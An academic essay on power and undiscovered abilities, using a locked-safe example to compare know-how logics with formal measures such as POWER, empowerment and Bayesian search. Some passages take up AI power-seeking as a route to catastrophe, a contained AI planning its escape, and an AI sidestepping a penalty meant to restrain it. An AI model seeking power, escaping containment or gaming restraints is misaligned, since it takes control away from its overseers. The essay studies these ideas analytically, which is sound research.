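Defenders of the know-how view start from what power is for. The political theorist Peter Morriss distinguishes *epistemic* ability, which takes account of what the agent knows, from non-epistemic ability, such as Ruth's physical ability to press the right digits without knowing which they are. Goldman's *Toward a theory of social power* (1972) ties power to whether an agent would get an outcome if she wanted it. A knowledge condition follows almost immediately, because wanting the safe open will make Ruth press digits, but not the right ones. Miller's *Epistemic Actions, Abilities and Knowing-How* (2022) goes further and requires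 know-how for the ability to perform any non-basic action, meaning one that an agent performs by doing something else, such as opening a safe by pressing keys.

Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, similarly tests whether an agent has power over an outcome by asking whether it would come about if she favoured it. He uses a case from Morriss to show that helping to cause an outcome isn't enough to count as exercising power. A man takes out his wallet to give alms, and a thief robs him. The man helped to cause the robbery, but he didn't exercise power. An undercover police officer who took out a wallet to lure a known mugger would be exercising power, even though he made the same movement.

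Another of Abizadeh's cases, which he owes to Niko Kolodny, shows what discovery can add. A household god has arranged things so that whenever a Roman master tries to treat his slave badly, he ends up treating her well, and vice versa. Once the master notices the pattern, he gets his way by trying to do the opposite of what he wants. The actions available to him are the same before and after. The inclusive view implies that he had this power over the slave from the beginning, which is hard to believe because he failed every time until he noticed the pattern.

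But power doesn't always require know-how. Abizadeh also describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out before he says a word. If Ruth had helpers like that and one of them knew the combination, the safe would open whenever she wanted, even if she didn't know about the keypad. Abizadeh calls this power *elicitory* because it doesn't depend on the agent's intentional actions. The know-how view is therefore more plausible as an account of what Ruth can do herself than of everything she can get.

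Philosophers have separately defended ideas that can be combined into the search view. In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, agents have power over an outcome "to the extent that they can voluntarily determine" whether it occurs, which allows for degrees. In a definition quoted in *power and luck* (2012), the political scientist Keith Dowding equates power with the probability that you get what you want if you act, across possible worlds that differ from ours only in what other people prefer. Kearl and Willard-Kyle, in *Epistemic cans*, argue that being in a position to know something is being able to know it. If they are right, we can judge whether Ruth could find the combination the same way we judge her other abilities.

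Ruth's power over the safe would then depend on how likely she is to find the combination herself before some deadline, and on how much effort the search would take. The collapse principle, by contrast, gives her full power over the safe merely because she could become able to open it.

### Four locks

Suppose Ruth has an hour and each attempt takes three seconds, so she can make 1,200 attempts. If there are *N* equally likely combinations and she tries *k* of them without repeating any, her chance of opening the safe is *k*/*N*.

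| Lock | Combinations | Attempts available in the hour | Chance of opening it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three digits | 1,000 | 1,200 | 100% |
| Twelve digits | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,200 | about 1 in 830 million |
| Three digits, jams after three errors | 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Three digits, but she doesn't suspect there is a safe | 1,000 | 0, unless something alerts her | 0% |

The inclusive view gives the same answer in every row, since Ruth's fingers can enter the right digits each time. That seems wrong for the twelve-digit lock. Trying every combination would take her about 95,000 years without sleep, so she is in no better position to open the safe than someone who can't reach the keypad.

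Ruth can open the ordinary three-digit lock by starting at 000 and trying each combination in order. This takes 500.5 attempts on average, or about twenty-five minutes, and at most fifty minutes. If she has already opened three such safes this way, it would be odd to say that she has no power to open a fourth. The know-how view seems to imply this only if we assume that knowing how to open the safe means knowing the combination, since Ruth does know a method that will open it.

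That method depends on Ruth keeping track of the combinations she has tried. Her neighbour, who can't form lasting memories, might pick combinations at random and repeat some without noticing. His chance of success over 1,200 attempts would be 1 − (0.999)^1,200, or about 70 per cent. He could do as well as Ruth if he crossed off each combination on a sheet of paper and remembered what the sheet was for.

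Better equipment can also change whether Ruth can find the code to the twelve-digit lock. If the lock accepted a million codes a second from a laptop, she could try them all in less than twelve days. She still couldn't open it in her spare hour, but she would have a good chance if the deadline were a fortnight away. How easily an agent can find an ability depends on the agent's tools and deadline as well as on the ability itself.

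The jamming lock is different because failure is permanent. Once Ruth has made three errors, even the slip of paper under the drawer can't help her. The inclusive view implies that she has the power to open the safe until the third error, and that she will probably destroy that power by guessing. On the search view, she has very little power if she can only guess, but clues can increase it greatly. If a former tenant tells her the first two digits, only ten combinations remain and her three attempts give her a 30 per cent chance. She would therefore often do better to phone people who might have clues before she tries the keypad.

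A defender of the search view also has to say whether a 0.3 per cent chance counts as a very small amount of power or is excluded by a threshold, like the one in Jaster's success view of ability. A threshold is closer to how people talk, since nobody with one ticket claims the power to win the lottery. But it ignores small chances, which matter if the stakes are high or many people are trying. If a thousand tenants in identical flats each had three guesses, about three would get in.

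The safe is also unusually convenient to search because Ruth has a complete list of possible combinations. Each failure rules out one combination, so her next attempt is more likely to succeed. For an agent looking for abilities without such a list, the chance of success may instead fall after each failure. A theorem on discovery probability gives conditions under which the search will still succeed.

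### The logic of knowing how

A logic of strategies can express the difference between "some strategy would work" and "there is a strategy she knows would work". Naumov and Tao begin with a woman at a fork in the road. She knows from a sign that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, but not which is which. In one possible state, the left road leads to prosperity, and in the other, the right road does. The two states are *indistinguishable* to her, meaning that everything she knows is compatible with either.

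Naumov and Tao then separate three claims:

- *S*: a strategy exists. In the actual state, some choice leads to prosperity.
- *KS*: she knows that a strategy exists. In every state she can't distinguish from the actual one, some choice leads to prosperity, though it may be a different choice in each.
- *H*: she knows how. There is a single choice that leads to prosperity in all those states.

At the fork, *S* and *KS* are true and *H* is false, because going left works in one state and going right works in the other. *KS* and *H* differ only in the order of their parts. *KS* means that for every state there is a choice that works, while *H* means that there is a single choice that works for every state. If both states had prosperity on the left, *H* would be true even though she couldn't tell them apart. She only has to know enough about her situation for one plan to cover whatever she doesn't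 know.

This definition is common in the field. *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (2019) compares several logics of agency and finds the same idea of one strategy that works in all the states the agent can't tell apart.

Ruth's safe is like a fork with a thousand roads. There is one state for each possible combination, and any given three digits open the safe in only one of them. If she has a single attempt, *H* is false. With an hour, she can instead follow the plan "enter every combination in order until the door opens", which succeeds in all thousand states. Naumov and Tao's *H* covers only one step at a time, but *Strategically Knowing How*, by Fervari, Herzig and colleagues, develops a logic for a single agent whose strategies can take several steps. If the know-how view allows such strategies, it agrees with the search view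 that Ruth has the power to open the three-digit safe.

The two views differ again if she doesn't have time to try every combination. In forty-five minutes she can try only 900. Whichever 900 she chooses, the plan fails if the right combination is one of the other hundred. Under the logic, she therefore doesn't know how to open the safe, even though her chance of opening it is 90 per cent. Nor does she know how to open the twelve-digit lock in an hour, where her chance is about one in a billion.

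Naumov and Yuan give an example in which partial discovery matters but doesn't amount to know-how. A British convoy in the Battle of the Atlantic must choose between three routes. A German submarine will be on one of them, and Russian mines block one, but neither the British nor the Germans know which one is mined. If British codebreakers learn the submarine's route, the British know that a safe route exists, since the two dangers can block at most two of the three. They still don't know how to save the convoy, because no single route avoids the mines in every case they can't rule out. If the submarine and the mines are each equally likely to be on any route, independently of each other, the intelligence raises the convoy's chance of safe passage from 4/9 to 2/3. A measure of power that ignored this improvement would be incomplete.

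The logic can also describe an agent finding out how to do something. Suppose Ruth knows that the slip of paper is under the drawer but hasn't read it. She doesn't yet know how to open the safe, but she knows how to reach a state in which she will know how. Naumov and Tao write this as *HH*, the closest their system comes to second-order power. It is still narrower than second-order power because it leaves out any search that might fail.

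*HH* also depends on what the agent will remember. Naumov and Tao add an earlier junction to their example, where going left takes the woman to a fork with prosperity on the left, and going right takes her to one with prosperity on the right. Going left twice would lead her to prosperity, but an agent in this system knows only what her current state records, and the two forks look identical. *HH* is false because she will have forgotten which way she came when she reaches the second fork. In *Strategic Coalitions with Perfect Recall*, Naumov and Tao instead assume that agents remember their past, which would let her go left twice knowingly.

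### When someone else knows the combination

In *Second-Order Know-How Strategies*, Naumov and Tao (2018) use "second-order know-how" to mean that one group of agents knows how another group can achieve an outcome. The term doesn't mean knowing how to find out how to do things, although it sounds as if it should. They chose it by analogy with second-order knowledge, or knowledge about knowledge. A teacher who knows how a student can succeed has second-order know-how. So does the former tenant if she remembers the combination, because she knows how Ruth can open the safe.

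The main example is a near-collision at a crossroads. The driver of car *d* hasn't noticed a stop sign and is about to hit truck *b* from the side. The truck can escape by accelerating, but then car *a* has to accelerate too, or the two will collide. So *a* and *b* have a strategy in the actual state, but if *d* were slightly closer, the same strategy would cause a crash and *b* would need to slow down instead. Buildings hide *d* from *a* and *b*, so they can't distinguish these states and don't know how to avoid the collision. A third self-driving car, *c*, can see everything, so it can distinguish the states and knows how *a* and *b* can avoid the collision.

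The formal definition uses two groups, *C* and *D*, which may overlap. *C* has second-order know-how about *D* and an outcome if a single joint action by *D* would bring about the outcome in every state *C* can't distinguish from the actual one, whatever everyone outside *D* does. Ordinary know-how is the case where *C* and *D* are the same group. A group's knowledge here is *distributed*, meaning the group can rule out a state if any member can. This is roughly what the members would know if they pooled their information.

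Naumov and Tao prove that their logic is sound and complete, which means that its axioms yield all and only the formulas that are true in every state of every model of this kind. Apart from standard axioms for knowledge, it has four principles:

- **Cooperation.** Suppose one group knows how *D*1 can ensure that if *p* then *q*, another knows how *D*2 can ensure *p*, and *D*1 and *D*2 have no members in common. Then the two knowing groups together know how *D*1 and *D*2 can jointly ensure *q*.
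- **Strategic introspection.** If *C* knows how *D* can achieve something, *C* knows that it knows this.
- **Empty coalition.** If something is true in every state of the model, even a group with no members knows how a group with no members can achieve it.
- **Knowledge of unavoidability.** If *A* knows that *B* knows that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does, *A* knows this too.

Only the last of these was new to the literature, as far as Naumov and Tao knew, and it fails when somebody has to act. If Ruth knows that the former tenant knows that a time switch will open the safe at the next step whatever anyone does, then Ruth knows it too. But if Ruth knows only that the tenant knows which digits Ruth should press, she still doesn't know the digits and has learned at most whom to ask.

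The axioms do imply that if the tenant knows how Ruth can open the safe, Ruth and the tenant *as a group* know how to open it. That doesn't give Ruth the power by herself, since the tenant may not answer the phone. The logic describes who knows what and has no operator for one agent informing another, so it can't express how hard it would be for Ruth to get the combination. Sierra Miranda and Studer also distinguish levels of knowledge about strategies in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, and apply their model to Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. These levels don't describe agents' capacity to acquire new strategies either.

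Naumov and Tao's paper also lists four situations a group can be in: it has no strategy, it has one without knowing that it does, it knows that it has one but not what it is, or it knows what the strategy is. Ruth has no strategy for speaking Turkish this evening. She has one for measuring the table with her phone but doesn't know that she does. She knows that some sequence opens the safe but not which one. She is in a better position with the safe than with the phone because she can search deliberately for something she knows is there.

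### A safe she has never heard of

Now suppose the safe is behind a wardrobe and Ruth has no idea that it exists. Its lock has three digits, she has an hour to spare, and she badly needs the money inside. She is still physically able to enter the right combination, and if someone told her about the safe, she would soon open it. Nobody does, so she never tries. The search view seems to imply that she has no power to open the safe, and that she would have none even if the lock had only one digit.

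Abizadeh's test gives two answers here, depending on which outcome we ask about. If we ask whether the safe would open if Ruth favoured its being open, the answer is yes, because to want that particular safe open she would have to believe it existed, so the question assumes she has already found it. If we ask whether she would get the money if she wanted it, the answer is no, because she already wants it to pay the rent and doesn't know how to get it. The second question is the better test of her actual position because it doesn't assume she has the missing information.

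The logics of know-how have a related problem. Naumov and Tao say that the two vehicles at the crossroads don't know that a strategy for avoiding the collision exists. Yet in each of the three states they describe, including one with no car *d*, some joint action avoids a collision. If those were the only states the vehicles couldn't tell apart, they would know that a strategy exists. The claim therefore requires a further state, which the vehicles can't rule out, where every joint action ends in a crash. The full system may include such a state, since the three described are only a fragment of it. Ignorance in these models thus means being unable to rule out a possibility.

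The question of a safe has never occurred to Ruth, so she isn't trying and failing to rule anything out. The logics can't represent this, because their axioms include *negative introspection*, the principle that if an agent doesn't know something, she knows that she doesn't know it. The axiom implies that Ruth knows she doesn't know whether there is a safe behind the wardrobe, in which case she would move the wardrobe.

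The most promising way to defend the search view is to count searches that aren't aimed at anything in particular. Some people inspect every corner of a new flat, read manuals and press unfamiliar buttons. If Ruth had a 90 per cent chance of looking behind the wardrobe in her first month, and would certainly open the safe once she had seen it, her chance of opening it that month would be at least 90 per cent. An incurious tenant with a 2 per cent chance of looking would have much less power over the same safe, even though neither of them suspects anything today. Under the rule about an agent's own steps in Lehrer's analysis of "could have", a discovery would count if Ruth made it by poking around herself, but not if a burst pipe brought a plumber who moved the wardrobe.

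This reply explains why curiosity adds to an agent's power before the agent has found anything. It also means that Ruth's power depends on a fact about her flat that she has no reason to think about. A landlord who knew about the safe and her habits could estimate her chance of opening it. Ruth couldn't make that estimate unless she suspected there was a safe, and by then she would already be searching for it.

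## How do formal measures of power count abilities that must be found?

AI researchers have tried to measure power in general, mostly without considering whether the agent knows what it can do. Two of their measures, POWER and empowerment, can count Ruth as fully able to open the safe behind the wardrobe, even though she has almost no chance of guessing the combination. Researchers can adjust both measures to account for what she knows. They can also include her beliefs in the model, which lets them calculate what a search is worth to her before she starts it.

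### POWER and the policy nobody has found

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, represent each goal by a reward function, which assigns a number to every state the agent could be in. Their measure of power is then an average over many such goals:

> POWER(*s*, *γ*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × E[*V*(*R*, *s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)], with *R* drawn from *D*

- *s* is the state the agent is in now.
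- *R* is a reward function, and *D* is the probability distribution that says how much weight each reward function gets.
- *γ* (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. A reward one step away counts *γ* times as much as a reward now, a reward two steps away *γ*² times as much, and so on.
- *V*(*R*, *s*, *γ*) is the optimal value, the total discounted reward the agent would collect from *s* if it followed the best possible policy for *R*.
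- *R*(*s*) is the reward for the present state. The formula subtracts it because the agent can't do anything about where it already is.
- E means the average over the reward functions in *D*.
- (1 − *γ*)/*γ* turns the total into something like a reward per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as *γ* approached 1.

An agent stuck forever in a dead end with a reward of 0.6 per step and a discount rate of 0.9 has a total discounted reward of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Subtracting the first 0.6 leaves 5.4, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.6, the reward per step. If *D* draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end has an average reward, and so a POWER, of 1/2. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers, it gets the better of two draws, so its POWER is 2/3. With *n* such states, its POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1).

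POWER therefore measures how well an agent could do from a state, not how many goals would lead the agent through it, although *Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering* explains the measure partly in those terms. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one state has a POWER of 3/4 and another has 2/3, but the second is the better next step for two thirds of the goals, because the first state is a detour for them.

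The word "best" in the definition of *V* causes the problem with unknown abilities. Suppose Ruth gets one attempt at her safe, which then stays open or shut for good. If a goal favours an open safe, the best policy is to enter the right combination. Because that policy exists, the measure counts Ruth as able to choose between two lasting states and gives her a POWER of 2/3. Her POWER would be the same if the lock had twelve digits, or if it were a single button marked "open".

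Her real prospects are much worse. For half the goals she prefers the safe shut, so she leaves it alone and gets the better of the two rewards, on average 2/3. For the other half she has to guess the three digits, and 999 times in 1,000 she fails and gets the worse reward, on average 1/3. Her expected reward is about 0.5002, hardly more than in a dead end. The formula doesn't include what she knows, so POWER fits the inclusive view.

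### A captive and a dozen soldiers

Alexander Turner, the lead author of the POWER paper, raised this problem in a short talk in June 2020, which he posted on the forum LessWrong under the name TurnTrout. He was interested in power because he conjectured that if an AI system whose goals differ from what people want causes a catastrophe, it does so because it seeks power. He therefore needed a definition of power that matched what people mean by it.

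In Turner's example, a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. Most people would say you have very little power. But brains are "not secure systems", and Turner thought there was probably some strange series of twitches that would incapacitate every soldier who saw it. The best policy for almost any goal would start with those twitches and then pursue the goal. Your average optimal value is therefore still high, even though the soldiers will kill you.

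Readers disagreed about whether such twitches exist. One replied "What?", another cited epilepsy as evidence that something like them must exist, and a third found the idea plausible but perhaps not probable. The argument doesn't depend on them, because Ruth's twelve-digit lock raises the same difficulty and nobody doubts that it has a combination.

Turner's favourite solution was to measure how well you *would* achieve various goals rather than how well you *could*. It uses a hypothetical learning algorithm, about as capable as a human, that takes in a history of observations and a goal and produces a policy. To measure the captive's power, we give the algorithm the captive's history and a series of goals, then average how well the resulting policies achieve them. The algorithm wouldn't come up with the twitches, so the captive's score is low. Turner added that this also makes sense of power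 in a universe where everyone has only one possible course of action, since we can still ask what the same algorithm would have done with a different goal.

The AI researcher Daniel Filan objected that many agents don't have a place to insert a goal. A learning algorithm does, but the program it produces, such as one trained to play Atari games, can't simply be given a new goal. The program may have a goal somewhere in its neural network, and changing some numbers there might redirect it. Turner agreed that this was a problem for anyone who wanted to carry out the measurement, but he defended the idea as a conceptual tool for understanding what people mean by power, even if a person doesn't really divide into a goal and an algorithm.

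### Which policies can an agent find?

Ben Pace, another member of the audience, thought a lot depended on what counts as an "attainable" policy. He didn't know how to specify which solutions a human could find, and he found it no easier for AI systems, which might at some point cross a threshold and become able to take much more control. Turner suggested limiting how much history the algorithm receives or how long it searches, but admitted he had no clean answer yet.

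An appendix to the POWER paper notes that there is a policy on which you choose the winning lottery ticket. Turner and colleagues then calculate POWER using the policy the agent would actually use for each goal, informally the best one it knows about, instead of the optimal policy.

Their example is a building with two rooms. The left room has two exits, and half of the available actions lead to each. The right room has three exits, but two of them can each be reached by only one action out of a total written as 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Every other action leads to the third exit. An agent that starts with no knowledge acts at random and, with rewards drawn as before, scores 1/2. It will probably soon learn how to reach the three easy exits, which raises its score to 3/4. If it knew how to reach all five, it would score 5/6, the same as its ordinary POWER.

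The two measures rank the rooms differently. Ordinary POWER is higher in the right room because it has three exits and the left room has two. But an agent that knows only the easy exits can use two on the left and one on the right, so it keeps more usable power by going left.

The revised measure describes first-order power well. Subtracting it from ordinary POWER doesn't give second-order power, because the result measures how much there is to find but not how hard it is to find, which was Pace's question. In the building, the difference is 5/6 − 3/4, or 1/12. It would still be 1/12 if the right room had only ten possible actions, even though the agent would then find the hidden exits within minutes.

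Rob Miles asked how to separate present power from the potential for power in the future. His example is an AI system that its developers have cut off from the outside world, and that thinks of a good plan for getting out. If getting out gives it more power, doesn't it in some sense have that power already?

Turner called this "the big issue" with defining power as optimal value. He appealed to *conservation of expected evidence*, a consequence of probability theory by which your present estimate of something must equal the average of the estimates you expect to have later. If you are sure that tomorrow's weather forecast will make you more confident of rain, you should be more confident already. Likewise, an agent with consistent beliefs can't expect its power to grow as its plan unfolds, because its estimate of its power already accounts for the plan. That estimate changes only when something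 surprises the agent. If you think escape is too hard and then someone lets you out, you think you have much more power than before.

In a comment on the talk, a reader proposed restraining an AI system by penalising any action after which the system would expect to be much better at achieving many different goals. A single step towards a button that grants omnipotence would then bring a large penalty, because a system that took one step would expect to take the rest. But the reader noted that the system might avoid the penalty if the first step also lay on the way to its ordinary goal, since it might then not expect to continue to the button.

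Turner's answer is close to the dated collapse principle, since it counts an agent with a reliable plan for getting a power as already having it. This is reasonable if "power" means everything the agent expects to achieve, including by searching. But Miles could still ask about the abilities the agent can use today, and those can grow exactly as planned. For example, Ruth can confidently expect to know more Turkish in a year than she does now.

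### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as the amount of control or influence an agent "has and perceives" (quoted in Abel, Bowling and colleagues, *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, 2025). It measures how much information an agent's actions can carry into what it later observes, without reference to the agent's goals. If a switch always turns a lamp on or off, the choice of position carries one bit, because one yes-or-no answer describes the result. A dial with eight distinguishable settings carries three bits, and a switch with a cut wire carries none.

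Formally, the agent picks a sequence of *n* actions at random, with probabilities it chooses. Its empowerment is the highest mutual information it can achieve between the actions and the observation that follows them. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about.

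The result depends on whose description of the world the calculation uses. If Ruth has one attempt at the safe, a calculation based on the real lock gives one bit, because she could enter the right combination half the time and a wrong one the other half, and her choice would determine whether the safe opened. In her model, every combination has the same 1-in-1,000 chance of opening the safe, so choosing one over another makes no difference. She can only decide whether to try at all, and that choice carries about 0.0005 bits.

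The problem is worse with her phone. Her model has no action that leads to a measurement of the table, so an agent computing empowerment from that model would leave out the measuring function and get the same result for a phone that lacked it. The result also wouldn't reflect the difference between Ruth and someone who tries every button, because it is based on what the agent thinks its actions do now. The model could also overstate Ruth's control, for example if she believed that a disconnected switch worked the heating.

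The phrase "has and perceives" doesn't settle which description to use. The formula requires only that the effects of the agent's actions reach its sensors, not that the agent know which action has which effect.

The 2005 definition also fits poorly with how people usually search, because it covers *open-loop* agents, which fix the whole sequence of actions in advance. Ruth could plan to try every combination from 000 to 999, but if she uses the slip of paper under the drawer, she can't decide what to type until she has read it. Abel and colleagues describe a later version by Philippe Capdepuy (2011) that allows *closed-loop* agents, which respond to what they observe. That version can cover finding something and then using it, provided the model includes the search.

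Abel and colleagues also point out that restricting the set of available policies, for example by limiting the agent's memory or computation, never increases its empowerment. One could therefore exclude policies that the agent couldn't find, much as Turner proposed for POWER, but one would still have to decide which policies those are.

Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. In one of their small examples, the result depends on whether that number is even or odd. In another pair of examples, two states have equal empowerment, though one gives the agent more control over the course of events. In that state, the agent can choose an early outcome and a late one independently, whereas in the other the first choice fixes the second. They concede that a version covering whole sequences of observations might fix this.

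### Influencing and being influenced

An agent that only influences its surroundings learns nothing from them. Abel and colleagues define *plasticity* as how much information an agent's observations carry into its later actions. An agent that repeats one action or follows a fixed list of actions, regardless of what it observes, has no plasticity.

Mathematically, an agent and its environment each receive one signal and send out another, so the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a game of poker. Bob observes Alice's actions, so her influence on him is his capacity to respond to her. With more chips, she can make more bets, which gives Bob more to react to.

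They also prove that an agent's plasticity and empowerment, measured over the same stretches of time, can't add up to more than a fixed limit. The limit depends on the length of the interaction and the number of possible actions and observations. Over ten exchanges with two possible observations and four possible actions, it would be about ten bits, because each observation can carry one bit. If the agent used all ten bits to control what it saw, it could learn nothing from the environment in that time.

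Their illustration is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, a coin toss decides whether the light is on and the lever does nothing. The lever works more often in each room further right, until in the last room it controls the light completely. If there are eleven rooms, numbered 0 to 10, the lever in room 3 works 30 per cent of the time and the coin decides otherwise. The mouse learns the most about the coin in the leftmost room, where it has no control, and learns nothing new in the rightmost room, where it has full control. If the coin's bias slowly drifted, a mouse that stayed in the rightmost room would never find out.

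The limit applies only when both quantities cover the same period, so it doesn't imply that learning makes an agent weaker in the long run. Abel and colleagues note that an agent can alternate between phases of high plasticity and high empowerment. Ruth can spend two years mostly listening to her Turkish teacher and then use what she has learned to run a meeting. But the result does explain part of what she gives up by searching, since for some of the time she spends finding out what the world is like, she isn't shaping it.

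Plasticity is closer to being changeable than to being able to change oneself, so it isn't a measure of second-order power. A weathervane responds to every gust but never gains an ability. A person who believes every advertisement they see has plenty of plasticity, but may end up able to do less.

Plasticity can also be zero when an agent is plainly learning. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic environment gives zero plasticity, because its observations couldn't have been different and so carry no information. If Ruth taught herself Turkish from a book whose pages never change, her plasticity would be zero, even if the book greatly changed what she could say. Abel and colleagues suggest variants that look at an agent's memory, beliefs or policy instead of its outward actions. An agent with limited memory might find even a predictable environment surprising, and these variants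 could detect what it learned.

### Making beliefs part of the state

A *Bayes-adaptive MDP* deals with learning more directly. The agent is unsure of the transition probabilities, so the state includes its current beliefs about them as well as its situation. Any action can change both. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, and takes these future updates into account when it chooses actions. Learning something therefore moves the agent to a new state, which has a value like any other state.

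Suppose Ruth earns £50 each Saturday selling bread at a market. She has never tried drawing portraits there. She would earn £100 a day if she has the knack and nothing if she doesn't. She thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she has it, and she would find out after one day of trying.

If the market has only one Saturday left, she should sell bread for £50, because drawing would earn her an average of 0.4 × £100 = £40. With two Saturdays left, selling bread on both earns £100. If she draws on the first, she has a 40 per cent chance of earning £100 on both days, and a 60 per cent chance of earning nothing on the first and going back to bread on the second. Her average earnings are then 0.4 × £200 + 0.6 × £50 = £110. Drawing on the first Saturday earns £10 less on average than selling bread, but what she learns raises her average earnings on the second by £20.

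An ordinary MDP in which each day of drawing had an independent 40 per cent chance of success would not capture this. Drawing on both days would be worth only £80, and Ruth would learn nothing about the second Saturday from succeeding on the first. The same unrecognised knack is worth more to someone who has longer to use it. With ten Saturdays left, one day's trial raises Ruth's expected total from £500 to £670.

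One could also compute POWER in a model of this kind, as the average over goals of the best an agent can do *given its present beliefs*. With a single attempt at the safe, Ruth's POWER would then be 0.5002, because no policy can depend on a combination she hasn't learned. If she had unlimited attempts at the three-digit safe and cared enough about the future, her POWER would be close to 2/3. Of the formal work on power, this comes closest to the search view, because it accounts for both the chance of finding an ability and the time the search takes.

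The model still assumes too much about Ruth's intelligence. Suppose the landlord tells her that the twelve digits are those of pi, starting at the billionth place. In the model she now knows the combination, because she is assumed to work out every consequence of what she believes. In reality she needs a computer and instructions for calculating the digits. The best plan for exploring can be as hard to find as the twitches that would save the captive. For most realistic problems nobody can calculate it exactly, because the number of possible beliefs grows too quickly.

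The safe behind the wardrobe is a worse problem. If Ruth's beliefs give it zero probability, no evidence can change that, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability and zero times anything is zero. Some models therefore add an explore action that can reveal actions missing from the agent's list. Using the landlord's beliefs instead of Ruth's would give a sensible estimate of her chances, but also plans she has no reason to follow.

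### What a search is worth

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Martin Weitzman, 1979) gives a simple rule for searching a set of closed boxes, each containing a prize. You know what each box costs to open and the odds of each possible prize. You can open the boxes in any order and stop whenever you like, but you keep only the best prize you have found.

Suppose Ruth's landlord lets her sell the first safe, the one with the forgotten combination. A dealer will pay £50 for it locked, or £100 if she can open it for him. For £5 she can telephone the former tenant abroad, who has a 20 per cent chance of remembering the combination. Ruth has three ways of working out what she can expect:

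| What the calculation includes | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| Only what she can do already | £50 |
| The option of paying for the call | 0.2 × £100 + 0.8 × £50 − £5 = £55 |
| The tenant's answer, free of charge | 0.2 × £100 + 0.8 × £50 = £60 |

The first calculation leaves out the search. Ordinary POWER is most like the last, which leaves out the effort the search takes. If an agent could open the safe by calling for the combination, the best policy would already include it, so the call would be unnecessary.

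Ruth's second-order power adds £5 here, the difference between £50 and £55. The call has a 20 per cent chance of bringing in an extra £50, so it is worth making if it costs less than £10.

In Weitzman's rule, each box has a *reservation value*, the sure amount that would make you indifferent between opening the box and leaving it closed. For the telephone call, it is the price *z* at which 0.2 × (£100 − *z*) equals the £5 cost, so *z* is £75. If a second dealer offered £80 for the locked safe, Ruth should take it and save her £5. The rule is to open the box with the highest reservation value first, and to stop when the best thing you have is worth more than the reservation value of every remaining box.

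The order of search matters if there is more than one place to look. Ruth might also spend £2 searching for the manual, which she has a 50 per cent chance of finding. It would show her how to unbolt the safe without denting it, which would raise the price of the locked safe to £60. The manual's reservation value is £56, lower than the call's, so under Weitzman's rule she should call first, even though the manual seems the safer bet, and skip the manual if the tenant remembers. That order is worth £57.40 on average, compared with £57 if she looks for the manual first. Weitzman's rule tends to favour options with a small chance of a large gain, because a searcher who fails can fall back on what she already has.

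The same search is also worth less to people with better alternatives. If the locked safe were worthless, the option of calling would add £15 to Ruth's prospects instead of £5, and if the safe were worth £75, the option would add nothing. Under a measure based on the value of search, an agent's second-order power would therefore fall as its first-order power grew, even if the agent remained just as good at finding things. To compare how well two agents search, we would have to give them the same alternatives.

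These figures also help with Miles's question. After paying £5 for the call, Ruth will have £95 if the tenant remembers and £45 if he doesn't. The average is 0.2 × £95 + 0.8 × £45 = £55, which is what she expected before the call. That £55 already includes her "potential" power, and as Turner said, she can't expect to gain from the search if she has already counted it. If she had counted only what she could do before the call, she would have started from £50 and could expect to gain £5.

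Weitzman's box problem is much simpler than most searches for new abilities. Ruth knows which boxes exist and what the odds are, opening one tells her nothing about the others, and she can always take the £50 if she fails. The £50 is no longer guaranteed if the lock jams after three errors and a jammed safe is worth less to the dealer. When the new ability is a language, trying one can tell her about others, since a month of Turkish would tell her something about how well she would learn Kazakh.

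### Whose goals count?

In the dealer example, Ruth's only goal is to make money. POWER is calculated over a distribution of goals, *D*, and the result can depend heavily on which distribution we choose. In the extreme case given by Turner and colleagues, *D* contains only the goal of being switched off, so being switched off has the highest possible POWER.

After Turner's talk, the LessWrong user habryka argued that averaging over goals requires someone to decide how much each goal counts, and that with a strange enough selection of goals there would be no reason to seek power at all. Turner replied that if the number of states is finite, we can treat them neutrally, for example by drawing each state's reward independently from the same distribution. He thought this would recover the normal idea of power without much information about which goals are reasonable. He acknowledged that a neutral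 choice was less clear for utility functions in general, of which there are infinitely many.

The published paper has a second answer that avoids having to pick a single distribution of goals. Any distribution can be changed by reshuffling which states get which rewards. If one state offers a copy of all the options that another does, and perhaps more, then at least as many of the possible reshufflings give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less. This approach still treats every reshuffling as equally important.

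Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows why that is a problem. He imagines giving an agent the option of entering "Dreamland", a large network of states that it can move around freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the mathematics implies that most reshuffled goals favour going in. Thorstad expects a sophisticated agent to notice that the states are all much the same and to value them similarly. If so, counting states isn't enough, and someone has to specify which differences between them matter.

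Dreamland causes the same problem when we measure newly acquired abilities. If Ruth learned to hum a thousand slightly different notes, and a modeller listed each as a separate state in which she could remain forever, her POWER from humming would be 1,000/1,001. Being able to open or shut a safe would give her only 2/3. Empowerment has the same problem even though it doesn't use goals, because a thousand notes that she can tell apart carry almost ten bits and the safe carries one. On either measure, an agent could score highly for discovering abilities by finding many variations on something useless.

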